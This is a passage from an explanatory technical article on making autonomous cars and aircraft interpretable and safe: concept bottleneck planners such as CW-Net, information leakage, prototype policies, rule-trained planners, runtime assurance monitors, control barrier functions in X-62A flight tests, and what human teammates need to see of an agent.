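Most of these methods therefore fail on camera images. A tree could test individual pixels, but "is pixel 40,112 redder than 90?" explains nothing, and the answer changes if the camera tilts slightly. VIPER's Pong tree and the *Code to Control* programs instead received the positions of objects, which software can extract reliably from a simple video game. In a car, a neural network has to find the objects, and that network remains opaque. Engineers can also train the network to output named concepts as an intermediate step towards its decision, as Kenny and colleagues did with their test car.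 Either way, the proof covers only what happens after recognition. An engineer can prove that a tree always brakes when its inputs include a cyclist 12 metres ahead, but the car will not brake if the network that supplies those inputs misses the cyclist.

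## Can readable structure be built into a large network?

Engineers can put readable structure inside a network instead of replacing it with a tree or a program. For example, they can design it to represent each situation in named concepts before it scores a path, or train it on explicit driving rules. The network can still handle complicated inputs, and people can check at least one step between the input and the action.

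### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that scores named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and passes only those scores to the rest of the network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in 2020, when they applied it to knee X-rays and photographs of birds. In a planner that scores candidate paths, it has the form

r = R(C(z))

Here z is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute for the scene and one candidate path. C turns z into concept scores, and R turns those into the path's score r. R is usually simple, often a weighted sum. An ordinary planner computes r directly from z.

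Developers can train the whole network at once or start from one that is already trained. In the second case, they *freeze* the layers that compute z, keeping their weights fixed, and train only C and R. They need a large set of scenes labelled with the concepts present in each.

Suppose a planner has two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" with a weight of −3 and "keeping up with traffic" with a weight of 2. For the path that continues ahead, the concept scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so r = −2.7 + 1.6 = −1.1. For the braking path, they are 0.2 and 0.1, so r = −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, and the planner brakes. An engineer who suspects that there is no stopped vehicle can set that concept to zero for both paths. The totals become 1.6 and 0.2, and the planner continues ahead. Changing a concept's score in this way is called an *intervention*, and here it confirms that the stopped-vehicle concept caused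 the braking. In an ordinary network, she would first have to find where the concept is represented.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network on a real car

Kenny and colleagues, a team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, built such a bottleneck, the *Concept-Wrapper Network* (CW-Net), into the test car described in the first section. They released a first account in 2024 and published the study in *Nature* in September 2026. They froze the earlier layers of Motional's planner, replaced its final scoring layer with C and R, and trained the new layers to recognise the concepts and reproduce the original planner's decisions. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set contained 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

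The bottleneck changed the driving metrics by less than 1 per cent on nuPlan, a public benchmark that replays recorded city driving in a simulator, though average metrics can hide differences in rare situations.

The concept scores were much less accurate. The 2024 version reports a recall of 77 per cent, meaning that CW-Net detected a concept in about three-quarters of the cases where it was present. Precision was 23 per cent, so more than three-quarters of its detections were false. Low precision is common for rare concepts. For example, if a concept is present in 200 of 10,000 scenes, CW-Net would find 154 of them, and false alarms in only about 5 per cent of the other scenes (about 516) would reduce precision to 23 per cent. The display would often mislead a driver who treated it as a description of the road. It is more useful as a record of what the planner is responding to, including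 its mistakes.

The track tests depended on this difference. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says Motional used an early experimental planner with notable gaps. One gap produced the phantom vehicle that made the car stop beside a traffic cone, which Tomov attributes to the planner's past training data. The display showed the team the right concept to investigate, but not what in the scene had triggered it.

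In the cyclist test, the perception system detected the rider but the planner ignored them, so a backup system stopped the car. The safety driver at first assumed that the planner had also taken the rider into account. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the low cyclist score made the driver more cautious before investigators had established the full cause.

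For the remaining event, which involved parked cars, the team used a parallel version of CW-Net. This version computes the concept scores alongside the original path scores and does not feed the concept scores into R. The display can still show what the network has recognised, but the concepts do not affect how the car drives. This event is therefore evidence about how people use concept displays, not about decisions that pass through a bottleneck.

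### What the human studies measured

In the 2024 version, 120 people judged events from the track. Their average agreement with the safety driver's wrong belief was 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 without them. The team dropped a fourth case in which the displayed concept did not cause the car's behaviour, but people's beliefs shifted there too. Participants evidently could not tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one, so the benefit in the other cases depended on the explanations being correct.

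The *Nature* version reports different studies. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another analysed results from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The Rundown reports that the concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. A person was driving during the public-road recordings used in the 99-person study, so the planner whose concepts participants saw was not controlling the car.

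These studies measured beliefs and predictions. They do not show that the display prevents crashes, or that a driver can read it in time to intervene. Kenny and colleagues describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios. They found that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. Reading the display also takes a driver's eyes off the road.

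### Are the explanations causally faithful?

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the planner's decision has to pass through the concept scores. The architecture guarantees that two paths with exactly the same concept scores receive the same r. Neither a saliency map nor a vision-language-action model's written reasoning can offer this guarantee. Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. Motional's own cyclist test contradicts this, because the backup system did the braking and the guarantee covers only the planner.

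Even within the planner, a score may contain information about more than the concept it is named after. Suppose a planner scores only one concept, "vehicle ahead", and counts it as present when the score is above 0.5. When there is a vehicle ahead, the score is 0.80 if the traffic light is green and 0.90 if it is red, so both scores correctly indicate a vehicle. If R sets the braking to 40 × (score − 0.75) metres per second squared, the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared when the light is green and at 6 when it is red. The traffic light determines how hard the car brakes, but the display shows only "vehicle ahead".

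Researchers call this *information leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true label of the concept, Ĉ is the network's score, Y is the correct output and I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. In the example, whenever there is a vehicle ahead, the label is always "yes" and reveals nothing about how hard to brake. If the light is red half the time, the score reveals one full bit.

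Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a component of the bottleneck could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. Interventions then become unreliable, because changing the "vehicle ahead" score also changes the hidden information about the traffic light.

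A path planner is prone to leakage because it has to rank paths that may fit the same concept. For example, two candidate paths that run 20 centimetres apart may both be "approaching stopped vehicle". If r depends only on concept scores, the planner can distinguish these paths only by small differences in those scores, which the concept names do not describe.

### How much accuracy comes from leakage

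The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. In the traffic-light example, the car would then brake equally hard in both cases. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of bottleneck on three image collections. The models first had to recognise concepts, such as the parts of an animal, and then the object's class.

| Image collection | Accuracy with yes-or-no concepts | Accuracy with graded scores | Accuracy without a bottleneck |
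|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 bird species | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Models with yes-or-no concepts leaked almost nothing, but they were much less accurate on two of the collections. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true yes-or-no labels reached only about 12 per cent accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck with graded scores reached 71 per cent, so most of its accuracy must come from information missing from those labels.

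Driving probably resembles PartImageNet more than the bird collection, because a list of concept names leaves out exact distances, speeds and the curve of the road. CW-Net's close match with the original planner could therefore come from either an excellent set of concepts or leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage. The experimenter shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that an image of a truck may carry the labels for a frog, and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a true bottleneck should do no better than chance. A model with yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance, but LF-CBM, which uses graded scores, remained almost as accurate as before. A developer could run the same test on a driving planner.

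Some remedies keep graded scores but restrict the information they can carry. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, which leaves less room for other information. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, this method had the highest accuracy on bird species, but it recognised the bird concepts only 72 per cent of the time, against 95 or 96 per cent for the other methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that related penalties substantially reduced leakage, even after the experimenters had removed many of the concepts, and also improved accuracy. The trade-off may therefore be less severe than the table suggests, at least for images.

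*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that strictly limiting a model to its bottleneck can substantially reduce its task performance. For a car, a planner with some leakage may well be preferable to one that cannot tell whether a cyclist is 5 or 50 metres away. But the developer should then present the concepts as a partial explanation, and should test an intervention's side effects before relying on it.

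### Do the displayed concepts drive the action?

Another concern is that the concepts a person sees on the display may have little influence on the action. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested CW-Net's architecture for this in two simulated tasks. Their co-authors include Julie Shah, a senior member of the original CW-Net team. The researchers combined concept scores from situations with different labels and measured how far each score moved the action. They then calculated what share of the total effect came from *active* concepts, which are those labelled as present.

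In one task, a simulated aircraft follows another, and two of four concepts are active at any time, for example "lead pursuit" and "climb". CW-Net recognised the two pairs of concepts with 91 and 98 per cent accuracy, but the active concepts accounted for only 50 per cent of the effect, the share expected if it were spread evenly over all four. In a racing game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", the active concept accounted for 33 per cent, again an even share. Rountree and colleagues did not test the Motional car, whose planner and concepts are different, but these results show that passing decisions through concept scores isn't enough to make the displayed concepts the main cause of those decisions.

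Whether absent concepts should have any effect is debatable. A low cyclist score is a good reason to keep driving, and in Motional's test the low score alerted the driver. But a person reading a dashboard will usually take the highest scores as the reasons for the action. In the racing game, that reading would miss about two-thirds of the effect.

Rountree and colleagues propose CCW-Net, a network that represents each concept as a vector (16 numbers in the aircraft task). The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, so an absent concept's vector shrinks towards zero and contributes almost nothing. Training also penalises the network when absent concepts affect the output or when the active ones do not add up to the expert's action. With these penalties, the active concepts accounted for 94.5 per cent of the effect in the aircraft task and 89.8 per cent in the racing game.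 Most of the gain came from the architecture, since the shares were already about 88 per cent without the penalties.

The new design has drawbacks. In the racing game, its mean squared error relative to the expert's actions was about 28 times CW-Net's, although both drove the track successfully. In the aircraft task the errors were nearly equal, but there the vector's direction is unlabelled and free to encode how a concept is expressed. An engineer may learn that "climb" drives the action without learning what else the 16 numbers contain. The results also depend on accurate labels. With labels for only a tenth of the aircraft data, the share carried by active concepts barely fell, but with errors in a tenth of the labels, it dropped from 97 to 72 per cent. Recognition accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop.

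### Why did the network detect the concept?

A concept may rest on the wrong evidence even if it drives the action and carries no hidden information. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic bird images in which one attribute, such as wing colour, had been changed. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of cases, worse than chance, although most had recognised concepts in ordinary images with at least 95 per cent accuracy. They had probably memorised which attributes belong to each species and then inferred the attributes from the species.

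A driving network could take a similar shortcut. If nearly all the pedestrians in its training data are at zebra crossings, it may learn to base its score for the concept "pedestrian ahead" on the stripes. The score would be accurate on similar roads, and the car would brake because of it, so the explanation would be faithful to the planner's decision. But the car could still miss a pedestrian who crosses between parked cars. The concept score doesn't reveal this fault, though an engineer can look for it by editing the stripes out of the images.

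### Prototypes: deciding by comparison

A network can also base its decision on how closely the situation resembles known examples, called *prototypes*. If z represents the present situation and pₖ represents prototype k, the action is

a = w₁ · sim(z, p₁) + w₂ · sim(z, p₂) + …

where "sim" measures similarity and each weight w ties a prototype to an action. Suppose the first prototype shows a stationary lorry and has a weight of 6 metres per second squared of braking, while the second shows a clear motorway and has a weight of −1, a gentle acceleration. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.2, the car brakes at 4.2 − 0.2 = 4 metres per second squared.

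*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) describes how to train a policy of this kind. The developer starts with a trained agent, sets the weights by hand and chooses states that a person can recognise as typical. Training then adjusts only the layers that compare the current state with the chosen states, so that the new policy reproduces the agent's actions.

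The result lets an engineer look at the examples behind an action and judge whether they are relevant. If the car brakes hard on an empty road because the scene resembles the stationary lorry, she knows where to start investigating. But the network still determines which scenes count as similar, and two scenes may score as similar because both have low sun.

Choosing the examples by hand also requires expertise and may leave gaps. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that selects them automatically from the agent's recorded behaviour, and reports that the resulting policy performs as well as the original agent. A person still has to check that each chosen example has an obvious meaning.

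### Object lists and small circuits

The object list that passes from perception to planning in a modular car is also readable structure. In Motional's cyclist test, the cyclist was on the list, so investigators could rule out a perception failure and look for the fault in the planner. An engineer can also delete or move an object on the list and run the planner again. However, the list does not show why perception missed an object or how the planner weighs the objects it receives. The planner may not even use them, as the cyclist test showed.

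The planner PlanT (Renz and colleagues, 2023) also ranks objects by the weights its attention layers give them. The ranking suggests which vehicle to investigate. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods explain the inputs but do not measure how strongly a particular driving rule affects the path.

Earlier researchers tried to make the network small enough to follow. Their *neural circuit policies* grew out of work on the nervous system of a tiny worm. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) took the circuit that makes the worm withdraw when tapped, adapted it to simple control tasks, and claimed that people could interpret it cell by cell. When the circuit balanced a pole, one group of neurons kept the pole from falling left and an opposing group kept it from falling right. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues used a circuit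 of 19 neurons to keep a car in its lane.

With so few neurons, an engineer can plot the activity of each one during a drive. But the 2020 car needed a separate convolutional network for the camera images, which was as opaque as any other. Having few neurons also does not guarantee that each one has a single function. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) notes that even in a compact network, a behaviour may be spread over many neurons and entangled with others.

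### Training a planner on explicit rules

Ye and colleagues built driving rules into the training of a *diffusion planner*, which produces a path by gradually refining random noise. The original planner learned only to imitate recorded driving. Their version, RADP, adds penalties for collision risk, leaving the lane, speeding, physically unrealistic motion, discomfort and lack of progress.

The collision rule requires a clearance of

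0.5 + 0.8c + c² / 8 metres

where c is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, this is 0.5 + 8 + 12.5 = 21 metres. If the planned path leaves only 15, it is 6 metres short, and the penalty grows roughly with the square of the shortfall. Engineers can read, question and change this formula, which they cannot do with a preference for safe distances that a network has picked up from recordings.

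On nuPlan's hard test set, the rules raised the collision score from 87.0 to 92.1 out of 100 and the overall score from 68.9 to 70.6. The same extra training without the rules raised the collision score only to 88.4, so most of the improvement in that score came from the rules. The planner also drove more hesitantly, and its progress score fell from 92.7 to 90.1. On a different test set, the overall score dropped slightly.

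RADP also displays a "pressure" for each rule, which estimates how strongly that rule would push the current path to change. Computing these pressures exactly almost doubles the planning time, so a small extra network estimates them. It identifies the same dominant rule as the exact calculation about 71 per cent of the time. The pressures correlate only weakly with later risks in the simulation, at around 0.2.

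These pressures do not affect the path, but they are easy to mistake for the reasons behind it. If the planner steers well clear of a cyclist because it learned in training to keep its distance, the finished path satisfies the collision rule and the collision pressure is close to zero, even though the cyclist is the reason for the manoeuvre. A low pressure therefore does not mean that the rule had no influence. A high pressure is still useful to a safety driver, because it means the path may be about to break a rule. Red lights have no pressure because none of the six rules covers them.

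The rules also do not guarantee that the planner will follow them. They penalise bad paths during training, but RADP does not check its path against them while the car is driving. An engineer can read the collision formula to see what the developers wanted the planner to learn, but she still has to test whether the planner learned it.

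## Can a checked safety layer make up for an unexplained policy?

*Runtime assurance* adds the check that RADP lacks while the car is driving. A separate component monitors the policy's actions and corrects or replaces unsafe ones. Its design does not depend on how the policy works, so it can supervise a small network, a very large one or a human pilot.

The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

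### The Simplex design

Auto GCAS follows a design called *Simplex*, which control engineers proposed in the 1990s. It has three parts besides the policy:

- a monitor, which predicts whether the policy's next action would leave the vehicle unable to recover
- a backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify
- a switch, which passes on either the policy's action or the backup's

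The backup does not have to do the policy's job. A car's backup, for example, may only be able to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between backup and policy fundamental to Simplex.

The monitor must act before the vehicle breaks a safety rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup can keep the vehicle safe from there onwards. For a car at distance d from a stationary object, with speed v and maximum braking b, the condition is

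d − v² / 2b ≥ 0

At 20 metres per second, the car from the first section needs v² / 2b = 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, in which time the car travels 2 metres. When the car is 28 metres from the object, the policy proposes to hold speed. The monitor allows this because the car would still have 26 metres to stop at the next check. At 26 metres, the policy makes the same proposal. Holding speed would now leave 24 metres, which is less than the car needs, so the backup brakes at once and the car stops 1 metre from the object.

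For many vehicles no such formula exists. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that the whole manoeuvre is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that, with such checks, even the backup does not need to be proven safe in advance. If it fails to produce a new plan that passes, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. They used neural networks to control groups of simulated F-16s and proved that the aircraft would not collide, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

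The designer also has to decide when the policy gets control back. In the original design, the backup kept control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the network and retrains it after it proposes something unsafe. Returning control too early can make the vehicle switch rapidly between the policy and the backup, which wears out its actuators and alarms passengers.

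### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has standardized this design for aviation, mainly for uncrewed aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard applies to learned policies and any other "complex function" not developed under accepted practices such as DO-178C.

The designer sets limits that the aircraft must never cross, and a trigger threshold at which the backup takes over. Suppose the limit is a minimum height of 100 metres and the threshold is 150 metres. If the aircraft sinks at 10 metres per second, and the monitor and switch take two seconds, it loses 20 metres before the recovery starts. That leaves the backup 30 metres to pull up. At 30 metres per second, the aircraft would lose 60 metres in those two seconds and cross the limit before the backup took over. The standard therefore requires designers to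 account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and lets the threshold vary with conditions.

The policy may operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can recover from it. If the monitor works at speeds up to 60 metres per second but the backup works only up to 50, the policy may not fly the aircraft faster than 50.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind a draft of this edition in *ASTM F3269*. If the policy's function would have required Level A assurance, that requirement moves to the monitor, switch and backup, which are conventional components that can meet it. The developer can also update the policy with few changes to the approval, which matters because each retraining otherwise weakens the old test evidence. But complying with F3269 is not certification. An authority still has to accept the argument,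 and EASA's initial exclusion of learned components at Levels A and B still applies.

### Shields for rules about sequences

Some rules concern the order of events. *Temporal logic* expresses them with operators such as "always" and "until". A rule for a stop line might be

(not enter) until stopped

Under this rule, the car may not enter the junction before it has stopped. A *shield* tracks how much of the rule the car has already satisfied and blocks every action that would break the rule or make breaking it unavoidable later.

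A delivery robot, for example, must never run out of charge away from its charger. Each move uses one unit, and the robot is five squares from the charger with six units left. Moving away would leave it six squares from the charger with five units, too few to return, so the shield blocks that move even though the battery still has charge, but allows the robot to move closer.

To find the blocked moves, software works backwards through a model of the environment from the states that break the rule, marking each state from which the robot cannot avoid breaking it. The work grows quickly because each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of states. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small tasks with discrete states. A road shield would also depend on software that recognises stop lines.

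### Control barrier functions

For distances and speeds, engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. They write a function h(x) of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive wherever the vehicle is safe. A filter then picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The number α sets how fast the vehicle can approach the limit. h can fall quickly when it is large but cannot fall at all when it is zero, so the vehicle cannot cross the limit.

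Suppose a filter directly controls a robot's speed. The robot is 12 metres from an obstacle, must stay at least 2 metres away, and has α = 0.5 per second. Then h = 12 − 2 = 10. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes

−v ≥ −0.5 × 10, or v ≤ 5

If the policy outputs a speed of 8 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 5, but it leaves an output of 3 unchanged. At 6 metres from the obstacle, the cap is 2 metres per second, and it falls to zero at 2 metres.

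A larger α makes the safety layer interfere less but requires stronger brakes. With α = 2, the robot could keep going at 8 metres per second until it was 6 metres away. It would then have to slow at 16 metres per second squared, about twice what a car can manage.

### How the guarantee fails

The calculation above assumes that speed changes instantly. Suppose a car is already travelling at 8 metres per second when the filter detects the obstacle 12 metres ahead, and its brakes take one second to respond. It covers 8 metres before it starts to slow. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 4, so the car stops against the obstacle instead of 2 metres short of it. The engineer can include speed v and delay τ in the function:

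h = d − 2 − vτ − v² / 2b

At 8 metres per second, this requires 2 + 8 + 4 = 14 metres. The corrected filter can keep the car safe only if the sensors detect the obstacle from at least 14 metres away.

An error in measured distance also breaks the guarantee. If the robot's sensor always reads 3 metres too high, it reports 12 metres when the true distance is 9, and the filter allows 5 metres per second instead of 3.5. If the policy keeps requesting 8 metres per second, the robot hits the obstacle about 4.6 seconds later at half a metre per second, while the sensor still reports a distance of 3 metres.

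If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 3 metres, she can raise the minimum gap to 5 metres and restore the guarantee. But when the sensor is accurate, the robot will stop 5 metres from the obstacle, which may be too far to do its job. Increasing the gap also doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether.

### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

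command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The value of λ rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup does. The number β sets how gradually control passes between them.

Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break through a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a virtual fence. A safety filter kept the aircraft inside them in all 14 tests, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the filter's model simplified how the real controls responded. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot fought the filter, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard that none of the limits covered.

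The pilot in these flights was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Learned agents have flown the real aircraft, and the US defence research agency DARPA (2023) reported some differences from simulation in early flights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, in which it practised defensive manoeuvres before moving on to dogfights against crewed F-16s.

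FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board and that none had to intervene in the dogfights. Even if none had to intervene in any of the 21 flights, the zero-failure bound would only put the intervention rate below about one flight in seven. The evidence is weaker still because the software kept changing.

Test teams also restrict what the agent can encounter. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies as wingman to another aircraft. Runtime assurance is used to prevent a collision, and a safety pilot is ready to take over. The team also sets a minimum altitude to keep the aircraft clear of terrain, flies only in clear weather, and simulates every scenario beforehand. A good result would therefore be evidence for the whole arrangement, and it would be hard to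 tell how much runtime assurance contributed.

The flights have since become more ambitious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed jet in eight flights in 2026. A separate programme used an autonomous agent on the X-62A to test "enhanced safety rules", but the article gives no results. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision.

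### Learned certificates and their repair

Engineers can write h by hand for a braking car, but for many systems nobody knows a suitable function. Researchers therefore train a second network to supply one. Its output B(x), called a *neural barrier certificate*, usually has the opposite sign to h and must meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
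- From any state that is not unsafe, the policy's next step leads to a state where B is at most λB(x), for a fixed λ between 0 and 1.

If B starts at or below zero, the third condition keeps it there, so the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state. A verifier has to prove these conditions for all states, not only the ones used in training. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Unlike a Simplex monitor, the certificate depends on the policy, so retraining can invalidate it.

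A new obstacle can invalidate it too. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, propose to repair only the affected area, for example around a new obstruction in a mine:

1. Draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate outside it.
2. Inside the box, adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. This is a linear problem that standard software solves quickly.
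3. If that fails, adjust the policy as well. If that also fails, retrain both inside the box.
4. Verify that the vehicle remains safe when it crosses into and out of the box.

Lv and colleagues tested this on four small simulated control tasks, with five new obstacles in each. The repair succeeded every time. The first obstacle was harder, taking over 15 minutes on a pendulum task, but later ones usually took 10 to 90 seconds. Full retraining usually did not succeed within the two-hour limit. The reported average speedup of 17.3 times over full retraining is therefore based on only the three cases where retraining succeeded, with speedups of about 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals.

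A shield that intervenes repeatedly can use more computing than repairing the policy. When the two were compared on a task with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs and used 573 seconds of computing, while the repairs used 96 seconds. The shielded policy succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and the repaired policy in all of them. But a shield can act immediately, whereas a vehicle awaiting repair has to stop or rely on something else. The repair also assumes that the perception system has located the obstacle correctly.

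### Does the policy still need assurance?

Some engineers claim that a safety layer makes the policy's faults harmless. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may contain surprises, but holds that the architecture prevents them from affecting system safety. This is mathematically correct if the model, sensors and backup are as assumed, because the proof then holds for any policy, including one that chooses actions at random.

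In practice those assumptions sometimes fail, and then the policy's quality matters. Suppose a safety layer misses one dangerous action in 10,000. If the policy proposes such an action every 1,000 hours, one gets through every 10 million hours, compared with every 10,000 hours if the policy proposes one every hour. This calculation assumes that the policy and the safety layer fail independently, but a policy and a monitor that share a camera may both miss the same pedestrian. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller, and F3269 advises designers not to use it to compensate for a poor controller.

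The layer also enforces only the rules engineers have written. A minimum-distance rule would not have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, since the cars hit nothing. Preventing those passes would have required a rule about school buses and a reliable way to recognise their flashing lights.

A safety layer that intervenes too much can make a vehicle useless or lead people to turn the layer off. One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to disable the system. The developers ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Based on tests with pilots, they decided that a recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

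Some tasks have no safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane may cause the crash it was meant to avoid. An aeroplane can circle only while it has fuel. Two rules may also conflict, as when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by crossing a virtual fence. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, even if the aircraft may then cross the fence. A human fallback helps only if that person is ready to take over.

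Defenders of runtime assurance reply that its parts are much smaller than the policy and easier to certify. This argument is convincing for Auto GCAS. Its backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and its monitor compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map. Engineers can trace each part to a requirement and test it under DO-178C, without repeating that work when the policy changes.

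The reply is weaker for a car in a city, because no stored map shows where the pedestrians are. In Motional's cyclist test, the backup could stop the car only because the perception system had detected the rider. If the monitor needs a neural network to find people, the developer has to assure that network to the level the policy would have required. A monitor based on radar or laser ranging can avoid this by braking for any solid object in the car's path. It would be easier to certify, but it could not tell a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb from one who is waiting for a bus.

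## What must an autonomous agent show the people who work with it?

Some vehicles rely on a person to take over when their safety layer has no safe manoeuvre left. That person needs an accurate *mental model* of the agent, a working belief about how it decides and what it will do next. People who share a task with an agent also need this model when nothing goes wrong, because they plan around its actions.

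### Supervising and teaming

A supervisor watches a machine work and steps in when it makes a mistake, as a safety driver does in a test car. Teammates divide a job so that each depends on what the other does. Suppose a pilot sends a drone ahead to photograph a bridge and cannot choose her route until the photograph arrives. If the drone took a safe but unexpected detour, a supervisor would have nothing to correct, but the pilot's plan would no longer work.

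*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) calls this second arrangement human-autonomy teaming, in which people and agents have distinct roles and depend on each other. These teams need a *shared mental model* of the task and of who does what. EASA's Level 2 covers such teams in aviation.

In 2014 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out three requirements for working with an agent in this way:

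- *Observability*: the pilot can see where the drone is, how much fuel it has and what it is doing.
- *Predictability*: she can tell what it will do next, for example whether it will turn back when fuel runs low.
- *Directability*: she can send it somewhere else, and it responds in time to be useful.

Observability alone is not enough. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players can save time by passing ingredients across a counter. When a person tried this with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on handovers and the two worked separately, they scored 40. The person could see everything the agent did, but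 could not have predicted that a handover would stop it and had no way to tell it what to do.

### A drone that reports at three levels

Also in 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should display, called *situation-awareness-based agent transparency*. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it and projects what will happen next. For the drone, the levels might look like this:

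| Level | Question | What the pilot's display shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the agent doing, and what is its goal? | Flying up the east valley to photograph the bridge; fuel at 45 per cent |
| 2 | Why is it doing this? | The west valley is shorter, but cloud there would hide the bridge |
| 3 | What does it expect to happen? | Arrival in 6 minutes; 80 per cent chance of a clear photograph; 20 per cent fuel left on return |

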